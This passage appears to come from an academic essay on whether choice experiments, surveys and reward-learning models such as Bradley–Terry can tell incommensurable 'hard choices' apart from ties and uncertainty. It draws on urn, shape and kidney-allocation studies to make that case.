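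In a later experiment with real goods, described in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues asked some participants to choose between headsets and let others pay a small amount to defer the choice until the end of the experiment. According to Nielsen and Rigotti's *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022), 35 per cent of participants deferred, and people who could defer chose more coherently than those who could not. For most of those who deferred, a model with transitive but incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than ordinary utility maximisation did.

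The gap in consistency shrank as the experiment went on. Costa-Gomes and colleagues see some evidence that the people who had to choose were learning their preferences by introspection, without new outside information. Their choices would look the same whether they were discovering preferences they already had or forming new ones (which Wang would call resolving the choice).

Another approach is to let people choose several options from the same menu, so that someone who considers two of them equally good can take both. Georgios Gerasimou did this in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), requiring some participants to choose and making the choice optional for others. He compared their decisions with three models in which preferences are stable but may contain ties (options the person considers equally good), gaps (options the person cannot rank) or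 both. One of the three explained nearly 60 per cent of participants well. This method improves on a single forced choice because ties and gaps can produce different choices.

### Letting a random device decide

Cettolin and Riedl used a random device instead of a delay. Each participant made 21 choices between two urns, each holding 100 balls in red, black or both, and won €15 if a ball of their chosen colour came out. Participants knew the contents of urn A, which changed from all red to all black in steps of five balls. Urn B's contents stayed the same, without participants knowing how many balls of each colour it held. In each choice, they could also tick "I am indifferent between the two urns" and let a fair random device choose.

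The 21 choices are a series of small improvement tests, with the chance of winning from urn A changing by five percentage points at each step. Suppose someone thinks urn B offers a 40 per cent chance. She should choose urn A when it offers more than that and urn B when it offers less, so she could be indifferent in only one of the choices. If she uses the random device at both 40 and 45 per cent, she does not consider the improved urn A better than urn B, so she was not indifferent at 40 per cent.

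Cettolin and Riedl excluded 20 of their 55 participants for making plainly bad choices, such as turning down a certain win. Of the other 35 participants, 48 per cent used the random device at least twice. Most of them did so for consecutive versions of urn A.

Cettolin and Riedl tested whether these people were unable to notice the difference that five balls made, just as a chooser may not notice a slightly better trip. For another group, they replaced urn B with a sure payment of €7.50. In that group, 90 per cent of the participants they analysed used the random device no more than once, so people could evidently respond to five balls when they knew what the alternative would pay.

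A third group could win €20 from urn B but still only €15 from urn A. About 60 per cent of them used the random device more than once, and they tended to use it when urn A offered a better chance of winning than in the original version, as one would expect if participants had a range of probabilities in mind. In Cettolin and Riedl's example, someone who puts the chance of winning from urn B anywhere between 33 and 47 per cent might use the device in the original version when urn A offers a 35, 40 or 45 per cent chance. With the larger prize, she might use it when urn A offers a 45, 50, 55 or 60 per cent chance.

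Another explanation is that some people like to randomise. Letting chance choose between a known and an unknown urn reduces exposure to the unknown one, much as an investor spreads money between two funds. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, the published version of the study, added an experiment to separate the two explanations, based on the idea that someone who values randomising should be willing to pay for it. Of the participants with the puzzling pattern, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, and about a third as if they liked to randomise. The rest fitted both explanations. Roughly half of all participants showed the pattern, so about a quarter of all participants were clear cases of incompleteness.

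In a stricter test, reported in *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) showed 218 students pairs of shapes and offered 30 Canadian dollars for a winning bet on which was larger. Students could bet on the left shape, the right shape or a random mixture. For each bet, they also said how good a lottery would have to be to match it, and they could answer with a range. If the lottery they were then offered fell within that range, chance decided whether they got the lottery or the bet.

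Suppose a student gives the range 45 to 55 per cent for both bets. At 55 per cent, she acts as if she prefers a half-and-half mixture of the left bet and the lottery to the lottery itself. The same goes for the right bet. If her preferences are complete and she likes to spread risk, she should also accept an even mixture of those two mixtures in place of the lottery. But exactly one of the shapes is larger, so an even split between the two bets wins half the time. The overall mixture therefore wins with probability 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 52.5 per cent, which is worse than the lottery's 55. So a liking for spreading risk cannot explain her answers, but an inability to rank the bet and the lottery can.

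Students chose a random mixture of the two bets in 63 per cent of rounds. Their answers fitted indifference in 32 per cent of those rounds, and complete preferences with a liking for spreading risk in another 38 per cent. They fitted neither in the remaining 30 per cent. Halevy and colleagues treat this last figure as a minimum for incompleteness, because a student may lack complete preferences even when their answers are consistent with them.

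Their most telling comparison used two pairs of shapes with almost identical areas. One pair were squares, which can be compared by the length of one side, and the other pair were rectangles, which have to be compared on two. Students bet correctly 58 per cent of the time for the squares and 55 per cent for the rectangles. But half of them called the squares an exact toss-up, compared with 18 per cent for the rectangles, and 54 per cent gave a range for at least one bet on the rectangles, compared with 32 per cent for the squares. A model trained only on how often students won their bets would have had almost no information to distinguish the two cases.

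### Is this incommensurability or uncertainty?

These experiments make it difficult to maintain that people always have a preference or a tie. But the urns and shapes are hard for a different reason from the one that interests Wang. The difficulty is, in Wang's terms, epistemic, because participants would know what to choose if someone opened the urn or measured the shapes. Halevy and colleagues designed their task that way so that tastes would play no part, since everyone would rather win.

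Nielsen and Rigotti come closer to the kind of difficulty Wang has in mind. They asked 639 people to compare simple gambles, such as one that paid $14 if an online dictionary's word of the day was not a verb and $2 if it was. Each person answered the same questions in two versions, one that required a choice and one that also allowed "I rank Gambles 1 and 2 exactly the same" and "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2". An algorithm used all the answers except "I don't know" to work out which of two further gambles a participant would prefer.

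Of the participants, 39 per cent answered "I don't know" at least once, but participants as a whole gave that answer in only about 3 per cent of comparisons. Nielsen and Rigotti then repeated the experiment with about 300 new people who knew the exact probability of each result. The share who ever answered "I don't know" hardly changed, at 37 per cent. If missing information about the event had been the main problem, supplying it should have made a large difference. These participants were presumably still unsure how much risk they wanted to take.

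That puts the last row of the table into practice, and it is the best evidence here that some indecision remains once people know the facts. But it doesn't establish incommensurability as Wang defines it. An epistemicist could say that participants had a definite attitude to risk but could not work out what it implied. The finding also depends on an answer that participants gave in words, so it is as much labelled data as behavioural data.

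A record of forced choices lacks the information that "I don't know" answers provide. In 14 per cent of cases where participants had stated a strict preference, they chose the other gamble when they had to choose. Forced choices also broke transitivity more often than freely stated strict preferences did, in 4.0 per cent of cases against 1.7 per cent. But people reversed most on the questions that other people most often answered with "I don't know", with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 in the two halves of the experiment. A researcher with only forced choices could therefore make a reasonable guess about which comparisons people found difficult.

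Nielsen and Rigotti also suggest that reversals may reveal incompleteness that people are unaware of. On that reading, 98 per cent of participants had incomplete preferences. But carelessness or mood could also produce this figure, since someone with complete preferences who reversed 14 per cent of her answers for those reasons would almost certainly reverse at least one of about 45. Random slips could also explain the correlation, because they should be most common where two gambles are close in value. In favour of Nielsen and Rigotti's view, people tended to answer "I don't know" about gambles whose payoffs were further apart than those of the gambles they called equal, which suggests that they were not just failing to tell near-identical options apart.

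### Response times

There is only modest evidence that response times reveal a hard choice, though a website can collect them without asking users anything. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, people took 8.8 seconds on average to state a strict preference, 9.7 seconds to call two gambles equal and 10.5 seconds to say that they did not know. This is the expected order, but neither of the slower answers differed significantly from a strict preference. When participants had to choose, they took almost the same time on comparisons they had called unrankable (7.7 seconds) as on those where they had stated a preference (7.6 seconds).

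Halevy and colleagues found larger gaps. Students took a median of 48 seconds over the rectangles and 39 over the squares, even though they were about equally likely to bet correctly on both. But rectangles also require more mental arithmetic. Someone who multiplies two sides together may be slow without being conflicted, so a program that flagged slow decisions as hard choices would also flag decisions that were slow only because of the arithmetic.

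Timing might at best help a researcher rank many comparisons by difficulty, if their complexity can be held fixed. A two-second difference between averages over hundreds of people is not enough to classify one tourist's booking as a hard choice. She may have spent an hour on it because Lisbon and Barcelona were hard to compare, or because she was also watching television.

### When people reverse a moral judgement

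Gambles for a few dollars differ greatly from the choices that make this subject urgent. Studies of kidney allocation come closer. In *Moral Change or Noise?* and related work, Vijay Keswani and colleagues ask people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney.

An earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler et al., 2024), gave the same people the same comparisons in ten separate sessions. Participants changed their answers to controversial cases around 10 to 18 per cent of the time on average. They did so more often when they took longer to answer or found the decision harder.

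*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes each patient by eight features, including how many children depend on them, how many years of life they would gain, how much they drank before diagnosis and how long they have been waiting. Keswani and colleagues repeated six cases across sessions and twice within each session. On average, people changed their answers around 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the case. Repeating a case within a session is a useful precaution because someone who reverses within minutes probably hasn't reconsidered their moral outlook, whereas someone who reverses weeks later might have.

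These rates are well below the 50 per cent we would see if everyone chose by tossing a coin. But an average does not show how the reversals arise. Suppose two answers from the same person differ 14 per cent of the time. It might be that 28 per cent of people in effect toss a coin each time they see the case, while the rest never change their answer. Or everyone might lean the same way about 92 per cent of the time and slip otherwise. Many people in the first population may find the choice hard, while possibly nobody in the second does. Collecting ten answers from each person would help distinguish the two populations, but it would not show why some people in the first were choosing at random.

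In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), participants explained their kidney allocation decisions. Four changed their minds while reasoning about whether a feature of a patient was relevant. One came to treat the hours a patient could work after the transplant as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Another four said they needed more information, which might change their judgement. Two had no clear or consistent strategy.

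Some of these people were deliberating, some lacked information and some were improvising, but a dataset of their choices would show only whether each chose A or B. The participant who switched after reconsidering working hours would look the same as someone who switched after losing concentration.

The way AI developers collect preferences makes this worse. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out that people who compare two outputs from a language model usually have to choose one, even if they find the two incomparable. If they see the same pair again, they may choose the other. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such people will appear less than fully rational to a system learning from their choices. The system records a mistake even though they had no preference to get wrong.

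### How far Wang's objection holds

Wang says that behavioural data "rarely distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty". This is true of ordinary records, and may even understate the problem. Most tourists choose between a given pair of trips at most once. Prices, seasons and travelling companions change between bookings, so few later choices are true repeats. Customers who close a booking page may be torn between two trips, or may have gone to a cheaper site.

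A company could learn a little more by running an experiment. It might add free breakfasts to the Lisbon trip for a random half of the customers who were looking at both cities. Nearly everyone would choose a Lisbon trip with breakfasts over one without, so if the offer barely changed the share who chose Lisbon, few customers can have regarded the two trips as equally good. But the company still could not tell customers who found the choice hard from customers who firmly preferred one city or the other.

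The objection is weaker for experiments designed for the purpose. Cettolin and Riedl's urn experiment can distinguish options that people consider equal from options they can't rank, and Halevy and colleagues can do the same while allowing for people who like to spread risk. Wang wrote "rarely", so these experiments don't contradict the claim. Separating incommensurability from uncertainty is harder, because the researcher has to remove the uncertainty first. Nielsen and Rigotti did this by using gambles whose probabilities they could announce, but they still needed participants to say "I don't know".

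These designs also need many comparisons to find each hard choice. In Nielsen and Rigotti's main experiment, participants who ever answered "I don't know" did so about three times in 50 comparisons, and most participants never did. At that rate, a developer who wanted 10,000 such answers would need roughly 8,000 people and 400,000 comparisons, all about small sums of money. Nobody could run an equivalent experiment on Sartre's student, because he could not repeat the choice between his mother and the war every week for ten weeks, with a slightly better posting in England each time.

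## What people can report when asked whether a choice is hard

Researchers can ask people about choices that can't be repeated, such as the one Sartre's student faced. A single answer can also give them information they would otherwise have to infer from dozens of choices. A tourist who books a trip to Lisbon can say which of Wang's three histories led to her booking, for instance that she was torn for a month and then came round to it. People can also answer questions about choices they will never face, such as which of two patients should get a kidney.

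The drawback is that respondents have nothing at stake when they answer. A respondent may say "I can't decide" because she finds the options incommensurable, or because she lacks information, is bored or would rather not be responsible. Labels help only if people can report which reason applies and the survey lets them do so.

### Adding a coin to the survey

The simplest way to improve on a forced comparison is to allow a third answer. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tried this with 15 questions, each of which described two hypothetical patients by age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents, and asked who should receive the only kidney. One group of 60 people had to choose a patient every time, while another group of 62 could also answer "flip a coin". For each question, the majority patient is the one who received more votes.

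| | Majority patient | Minority patient | Flip a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose (60 people) | 751 | 149 | not offered |
| Could ask for a coin (62 people) | 581 | 74 | 275 |

People who could ask for a coin did so in about 30 per cent of their answers. Researchers who force a choice often assume that such people choose at random. If so, we could split the 275 coin answers equally between the two patients, which would give the majority patient 77 per cent of the votes. In the group that had to choose, the majority patient got 83 per cent. Another common assumption is that undecided answers can simply be dropped. The majority patient would then get 89 per cent, which is too high. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both assumptions, with p-values below 0.01. (Each participant supplied 15 votes, and a chi-squared test on the totals treats them all as independent, so the evidence is somewhat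 weaker than those p-values suggest.)

If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who wanted a coin toss would have had to choose the majority patient about 71 per cent of the time when forced to pick one. Many of them evidently leaned towards one patient but did not think their leaning should decide the choice.

McElfresh and colleagues asked participants about two patients who were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other had four. Participants overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker when they had to choose, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. They seem unlikely to have been torn between two important, conflicting values. In the small improvement test, the heavier drinker would be A and the lighter drinker would be A+, a slightly improved version of A. An engineer who treated every request for a coin flip as a sign of incommensurability would therefore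 record a hard choice between A and A+.

Some participants may have thought a coin was fairer, and others may have wanted to avoid responsibility, two explanations that McElfresh and colleagues consider. People may also hesitate because they care about the combined outcome of a series of decisions. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, discuss an egalitarian who wants two people to receive one benefit each. She can't say who should receive the first until she knows who will get the second. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of forced comparisons about single cases would reveal how much weight she gives to equality.

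### Looking for the reason in the pattern of answers

Researchers may be able to work out why people ask for a coin flip from when they ask for it. In a second survey, McElfresh and colleagues gave 132 people 40 comparisons each, again with the coin flip as an option. They set aside the 26 people who never used it and fitted several models to the answers of the other 106.

Five of the models represented different reasons for indecision. In each, a person scores the patients and becomes undecided under one condition:

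- the two scores are close together;
- the two scores are far apart;
- both scores are low;
- both scores are high;
- neither patient beats the other on every feature by a sufficient margin.

The last condition comes closest to a hard choice, but it was not the best predictor for anyone. Closeness was the best predictor for 29 people, two high scores for 22, and the other two conditions for 19 combined. A neural network, which offers no explanation, was best for 30.

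These results don't show that nobody felt conflicted. The conflict model rates each patient only by the feature on which they compare worst, however large their advantages elsewhere, and McElfresh and colleagues present it as just one way to model conflict. The models' predictions were also too similar to establish which explanation is right. After being fitted to 20 of a person's answers, the two-high-scores model typically gave each of the other 20 a probability of about 44 per cent. The conflict model gave 39 per cent, and guessing among the three answers would give 33. With differences this small, researchers would do better to ask people for their reasons.

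### What people say while they decide

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani and colleagues asked 20 Americans to explain their reasoning about three pairs of patients. They built the first pair for each person from two features that the person had just called relevant, so that each feature favoured a different patient. They took the other two pairs from an earlier study in which many people had reversed their answers.

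In the third pair, patient A had one dependent and would gain 10 years of life, while patient B had no dependents and would gain 20. The patients also differed in other ways, including how long each had been waiting. Twelve participants chose A and eight chose B.

One participant chose A because ten years might allow a child to grow up before losing a parent, but added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Another called the decision really difficult and chose B for the extra years of life, "in a spot of indecisiveness". A third thought the positives and negatives cancelled out, so decided by who had waited longest. That sounds like a tie broken by a lesser consideration. The first two sound more like people facing a hard choice, but a dataset of choices would record them as choosing opposite options.

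Keswani and colleagues count six participants who expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence. Flanigan and Si later searched the same transcripts, by hand and with a language model, for five markers of indecision: saying that the choice is hard, correcting oneself, going back and forth, hedging, and showing discomfort at having to choose. They found at least one marker in 18 of the 20 transcripts. Eight participants showed markers on at least two of their three comparisons, so between 26 and 34 of the 60 comparisons contained at least one.

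The difference between six and 18 comes mostly from what is counted. Flanigan and Si's definition of hedging includes phrases such as "probably" and "I guess", and anyone who thinks aloud about six features of two patients is likely to go back and forth, so 18 out of 20 is a generous count. The interviewers also chose the comparisons to be difficult, which makes this rate a poor guide to ordinary decisions.

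It is also hard to tell from the markers why someone hesitates. Flanigan and Si distinguish conflict, such as choosing whether to save your mother or 1,000 strangers from a runaway trolley, from indifference, such as choosing whether to save an old sandwich or a plastic bag. Someone might say "I'm not sure" in both cases. The participant who expected to lose sleep was also among the four who wanted more information, so a person can be both conflicted and uninformed.

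### Wang's objection to an "incommensurable" button

Interviews are too slow to produce labels for thousands of cases, so a developer would probably use a survey with fixed answers. An answer such as "no preference" would not distinguish hard choices from ties. An "incommensurable" option would help only if respondents understood it, and Wang doubts that they would.

People would find it difficult to report whether a choice is hard. A tourist who cannot choose between Lisbon and Barcelona would have to apply the small improvement test to herself and separate her doubts about the weather from her doubts about how much architecture matters to her. She might feel equally stuck whatever the source of her difficulty.

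Even specialists can confuse parity with a small difference between options. McElfresh and colleagues describe people who are undecided because the difference between two options is too small, and say that philosophers call this "the possibility of parity", citing Chang. But on Chang's view, options can differ enormously and still be on a par. The research team included Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher who has written on moral dilemmas. If such a team can confuse the two ideas, a respondent with ten seconds to answer probably will too, so Wang's objection to the button seems right.

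### Simple questions in place of the concept

However, respondents may not need the concept. A patient can tell a doctor where it hurts, and whether it hurts more when pressed, without having heard of appendicitis. In the same way, a survey could ask four ordinary questions and leave the classification to the researcher:

1. Which option is better, if either?
2. If neither is better, are they equally good?
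3. Would a small bonus settle it?
4. Would more information settle it?

In *Hard cases of comparison*, the experimental philosophers Messerli and Reuter (2016) point out that two questions are enough to separate hard choices from ties: which option is better, and whether adding a bonus to one option would make it better than the other. They gave lay people examples of both and concluded that people do distinguish them.

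They also report that most people facing a hard choice accepted all three judgements in the small improvement test. In a later paper, they describe this as a slight majority and say that about 40 per cent didn't follow the pattern. They call the pattern a failure of transitivity, but it doesn't show that anyone reasoned badly, because a careful person should make those judgements if the options are incommensurable.

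The later paper, *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice* (2017), shows how easily such questions can go wrong. Reuter and Messerli asked 151 people online to name two drinks, events or courses of study when they could not say which of the two was better. They then discounted one of them by 5 per cent. Participants who still considered neither option better then compared the discounted option with the same option at full price.

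| Choice | Neither better, even with a discount | Of these, called the discounted option better than the same option at full price |
|---|---|---|
| Two drinks | 21 people (38%) | 6 |
| Two events | 14 people (37%) | 3 |
| Two courses of study | 29 people (51%) | 17 |

Altogether, the discount did not settle the choice for 64 people, but only 26 of them agreed that it was an improvement. The other 38 apparently denied that the same drink, event or course is better at a lower price. By a strict small improvement test, then, only the 26 faced a hard choice, about 17 per cent of all participants.

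They probably didn't mean that. When Reuter and Messerli asked 103 other people only this last question, 85 to 91 per cent called the discounted option better. People who had just said that the discount made no difference may have wanted to be consistent, or may have taken "better" to mean "better by enough to matter". Either way, the order of the questions changed the answers. Some may also have reasonably thought that 5 per cent off a cup of coffee was too little to care about.

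A survey can reduce these problems by using a bonus that is clearly worth having and by asking a separate group whether it is an improvement. It should also offer the bonus on each option in turn. If it offered breakfasts only with the Lisbon trip, a tourist with a faint preference for Barcelona might say that neither trip is better and that the breakfasts would not settle the choice. Offering them with the Barcelona trip would settle it and so reveal her preference.

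The information question is harder to answer well, because respondents have to predict how facts they don't have would affect them. It would help to supply the facts hypothetically, for example by asking, "Suppose you knew the weather would be the same in both cities. Could you decide then?" An epistemicist could still object that this covers only the facts someone has thought to mention, and that respondents may not know how much those facts matter. But a developer who wants to predict which choices people find hard doesn't need to settle that dispute.

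Asking whether the options are equal may be the least useful of the four questions. People can call options equal when they mean only that there are good reasons for each. If this answer conflicts with the answer about the bonus, the latter is a better guide because it depends less on how the respondent uses the word "equal".

A fifth question, asking whether tossing a coin would be appropriate, would not distinguish hard choices from choices between equally good options. Reuter and Messerli found that most people were willing to let a coin decide a hard choice, and that the proportion was no different when the options were equally good. This is another reason not to treat the coin answers in the kidney survey as labels for hard choices.

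### One kidney, then a thousand scenarios

Take a simplified version of the third pair from the interviews. Patient A has one dependent and would gain ten years of life. Patient B has no dependents and would gain 20. Imagine a respondent who gives these answers:

1. Neither patient has the stronger claim.
2. Their claims are equally strong, she supposes.
3. It would not settle the matter if A gained 11 years instead of ten, or if B gained 21 instead of 20.
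4. It would not help to know that the dependent is six years old and that the medical forecasts are certain to be correct.

A separate group has already agreed that an extra year strengthens a patient's claim. The researcher would label the pair incommensurable for this respondent, even though she called the claims equal. The table shows how other answers would change the label.

| Which patient? | Would an extra year settle it? | Would the facts settle it? | Label |
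|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | not asked | not asked | Preference |
| Neither | Yes, whoever gains it | Yes or no | Equal, on the facts she has |
| Neither | Yes, but only if B gains it | Yes or no | Slight preference for B |
| Neither | No | Yes | Uncertain |
| Neither | No | No | Incommensurable |

Offering the extra year to each patient in turn also makes it easier to rule out a respondent who has exact scores but cannot detect differences of less than one point. Suppose she scores patient A at 5 and patient B at 5.6, and an extra year is worth 1.2 points. Giving the year to A puts A ahead by 0.6, which she cannot detect, but giving it to B puts B ahead by 1.8, which she can. Whenever the extra year is worth enough for her to notice on its own, giving it to a patient who already scores at least as high as the other produces a noticeable gap, so she would always answer yes to at least one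 of the two questions.

The bonus therefore needs to be worth only one point, instead of the two or more needed when only one option is improved. But the argument works only if she can compare two different patients as precisely as two versions of the same patient, and an epistemicist would probably deny that she can.

For 1,000 scenarios with 100 respondents each, a developer would need 220,000 answers if 30 per cent of answers to the opening question were "neither", which is about how often people asked for a coin in the kidney survey. The opening question would produce 100,000 answers. Each of the 30,000 "neither" answers would lead to four follow-up questions, since the bonus question has two parts, adding another 120,000 answers.

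Flanigan and Si consider a few tens of comparisons per person realistic. If each person considered 25 scenarios, the survey would need 4,000 people, who would give 55 answers each on average. At 15 seconds per answer, this would take about 14 minutes per person and 920 hours in total. Paying people $15 an hour would cost just under $14,000, so the number of answers is not a serious obstacle.

The quality of the answers might be a problem. Flanigan and Si warn that people may overuse an "undecided" answer to save themselves effort. A survey that asks follow-up questions after an "undecided" answer has the opposite problem, because people soon learn that naming a patient gets them to the next scenario faster. The developer could remove this incentive by giving everyone four follow-up questions, perhaps asking those who named a patient how confident they were. That would raise the total to 500,000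 answers and the cost to about $31,000.

The developer should also repeat some scenarios with the same people a few weeks later. Reuter and Messerli asked each participant about one pair on one occasion, so their results don't show whether someone would receive the same label twice. If the labels were mostly unstable, Wang's doubt about what respondents can reliably distinguish would apply to simple questions as well as to the button. A pilot study with a few hundred people could test how stable the labels are.

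### A hundred torn people or two camps of fifty

Suppose 100 people choose between patients A and B, and they split evenly. All 100 may be torn and pick at random. Or perhaps nobody finds the choice hard, because 50 are sure that a parent should come first and the other 50 are just as sure that the extra ten years matter more.

| | 100 torn people | Two camps of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Forced comparison | About 50 for A, 50 for B | 50 for A, 50 for B |
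| People who give the same answer when asked again | About 50 | 100 |
| "Neither" allowed | 100 for "neither" | 50 for A, 50 for B |
| Average label, with A = 1, "neither" = 0.5 and B = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When people can answer "neither", their labels completely separate the two populations, but averaging those labels makes the populations look the same again. Engineers often reduce several people's labels to one before they train a model, so the training data can lose this difference.

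Taking the most common label can be even worse. Suppose 100 people label 100 scenarios, and each person is torn about ten of them. If they are torn about different scenarios, each scenario might get ten "neither" labels and 90 for one patient or the other. "Neither" would never be the most common label, so the model would have no examples of a hard choice to learn from, even though people reported a hard choice in 1,000 of their 10,000 answers. To avoid this, a developer has to keep the share of each answer for every scenario. To predict particular people, the developer also has to record who gave which answer.

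Real data will usually include both people who are torn and people who decide by a firm rule. In the interviews, the 12 to eight vote on the third pair included someone who was torn and chose A, someone who was torn and chose B, and people who followed a firm rule. One of these participants said that years of life came first and that dependents mattered only if the years were close.

Hájek and Rabinowicz's account of incommensurability makes this difference easy to overlook. Wang quotes their comparison of an ambivalent person to a jury, in which each juror represents one permissible ranking of the options. Hájek and Rabinowicz say the model can represent conflict either within a person or between people. If both camps' preferences are permissible, the two patients count as incommensurable on this account, even though all 100 people have a clear preference.

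It is fine to call both situations "hard", but a system may need to treat them differently. People who are torn might be content with a coin toss, while people firmly on one side would think it had a 50 per cent chance of giving the kidney to the wrong patient.

### The wording of the question

Even a complete set of individual labels can only teach a model how people answer the question they were asked. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that people label the same object differently when asked a factual question about it than when asked to judge whether it breaks a rule that depends on those facts. If engineers train a model on the factual labels and then use it to make the judgements, they introduce a notable error.

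A survey about hard choices could easily make the same mistake, though Balagopalan and colleagues were not studying hard choices. It might ask whether each patient has some advantage over the other, which is a factual question. The answer is yes if one patient would gain ten years and has a dependent while the other would gain 20 and has none. It is also yes if one patient would gain 40 years while the other would gain one year but drinks slightly less. A model trained on these labels would learn to detect trade-offs, so it would flag the second pair as hard even though hardly anyone would find it difficult.

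A model would learn different things from other wordings of the question. "Is either patient a better candidate?" is about how the patients compare, "Can you decide?" is about the respondent's state of mind, and "Should the hospital toss a coin?" is about fair procedure. For the two patients who differ by one drink a week, many people would probably say that the lighter drinker is a very slightly better candidate, yet most would have the hospital toss a coin. A hospital that used a model trained on the coin question to find hard choices would therefore send this pair to a doctor, even though the patients are almost identical and have no competing advantages to weigh.

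## How learning methods represent the absence of a preference

People often say they are undecided when a survey lets them, but a model can learn this only if its learning method can represent indecision. The most common method, the Bradley–Terry model, can't represent it. Other methods treat people as undecided when the difference between two options falls below a threshold. Wang proposes an agent with several reward models that prefers one option to another only when those models agree.

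To compare these methods, suppose a tourist scores each trip out of ten for affordability and architecture. Lisbon gets 8 and 5, Barcelona gets 5 and 8, and free breakfasts raise Lisbon's affordability score to 8.5. She finds Lisbon and Barcelona incommensurable, so the breakfasts improve the Lisbon trip without making it better than the Barcelona trip.

### How Bradley–Terry invents preferences

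The Bradley–Terry model gives A a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) of winning against B, where r is an option's reward. Engineers choose the rewards that make the recorded answers most probable. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) sets out the standard procedure for language models, in which training raises the average log probability that the preferred response wins. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions, including that a single reward determines preferences, and notes that real data often violate them.

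Hard choices violate that assumption. Suppose researchers make the tourist choose 100 times between each pair of trips. She chooses Lisbon with breakfasts over plain Lisbon 95 times, but chooses Barcelona exactly half the time when it is paired with either Lisbon trip. In total, she chooses Lisbon with breakfasts in 145 of its 200 comparisons, Barcelona in 100 and plain Lisbon in 55.

At the best fit, the predicted number of wins for each trip equals the actual number. Barcelona won exactly half of its comparisons, so by symmetry its reward lies midway between those of the two Lisbon trips. We can set it to 0 and call the other two rewards d and −d. The predicted wins for Lisbon with breakfasts then have to add up to 145:

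100 / (1 + e^−2d) + 100 / (1 + e^−d) = 145

If d is 0.5, the left-hand side is about 135, and if d is 0.8, it is about 152. The solution is about 0.66, which gives these predictions:

| Comparison | Her answers | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon with breakfasts over plain Lisbon | 95% | 79% |
| Lisbon with breakfasts over Barcelona | 50% | 66% |
| Barcelona over plain Lisbon | 50% | 66% |

The model understates her one real preference and adds two that she doesn't have. It can explain why she nearly always picks the Lisbon trip with breakfasts only if that trip scores higher than the other Lisbon trip, but then at least one of them must score differently from Barcelona. The best fit spreads the error over all three comparisons.

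Collecting more answers would not help, because the solution depends only on the shares and on how often the researchers ask each question relative to the others. If they asked each question about Barcelona ten times as often as the question about breakfasts, the model would give Lisbon with breakfasts only a 57 per cent chance against plain Lisbon and 54 per cent against Barcelona. If they asked about breakfasts ten times as often instead, the chances would be 92 and 78 per cent. The tourist's answers are the same in both cases, so the strength of the invented preferences comes from the design of the survey.

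An agent that always takes the option with the highest reward would exaggerate the error. It would always book Barcelona over plain Lisbon, and Lisbon with breakfasts over Barcelona, for a tourist who has neither preference. The developer might not notice the mismatch. It is obvious here because each pair has 100 answers, but with only one or two answers per pair, nobody could tell whether the true rate was 66 per cent or 50.

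### Adding an answer for ties

Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to allow ties long ago. P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper published one version in 1967, and Roger Davidson published another in 1970. In Rao and Kupper's version, an option has to lead by more than a threshold, t, to be the likelier answer:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B) − t))

The same formula with A and B swapped gives the probability of B over A, and the remainder is the probability of a tie. If t is 1 and the rewards are equal, each option has about a 27 per cent chance of being preferred, and a tie has a 46 per cent chance. If A's reward is three points higher, the probability of a tie falls to about 10 per cent.

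Jinsong Liu, Dongdong Ge and Ruihao Zhu applied a Bradley–Terry model with ties to training language models in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024). They report that accounting for ties improves preference modelling. But they had no dataset of ties labelled by people, which they say is expensive and slow to collect, so their experiments can't show how well the method handles human indecision.

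A tie model, which represents a hard choice as a near-tie, can reproduce the small improvement test as it is usually stated. With a threshold of one point and no random noise, it describes a chooser who scores plain Lisbon 5, Barcelona 5.6 and Lisbon with breakfasts 6.2, but can't detect differences smaller than one point.

This would be wrong for a tourist who finds the trips incommensurable. If the breakfasts came with the Barcelona trip instead, Barcelona would score 6.8 against 5, and the model would predict that she takes it. But she might well remain undecided whichever trip included breakfast. No scores can fit that pattern if the threshold is fixed and the breakfasts are worth more than it.

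Benavoli and colleagues draw the same distinction. They describe a chooser who keeps both options when the difference in utility is below her "limit of discernibility", and treat this as a form of bounded rationality. They count keeping both options as incomparability only when she has several utility functions that favour different options.

### Letting the threshold grow with the conflict

Flanigan and Si avoid the problem by keeping the evidence for each option separate. In their model, a person has several priorities, each with a weight. For each option, the model adds up the weighted advantages that her priorities give it. This produces two totals, one for each side, and two thresholds turn them into an answer:

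- If the two totals add up to less than the first threshold, she is indifferent.
- If there is enough evidence but the lead of one side is less than a certain share of it, she is conflicted.
- Otherwise, she prefers the option with more evidence.

Suppose the tourist gives cost and architecture equal weight and is conflicted whenever the lead is less than 20 per cent of the evidence. Lisbon is three points better on cost, which counts for 1.5, and Barcelona's three-point advantage in architecture counts for the same. The lead is zero, so she is conflicted. With breakfasts, Lisbon has 1.75 against 1.5. The lead is only 8 per cent of the evidence, so she is still conflicted. But when she compares the two Lisbon trips, all the evidence is on one side, and she prefers the one with breakfasts even though it is only slightly better. (This assumes that 0.25 points is enough to count as more than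 indifference.)

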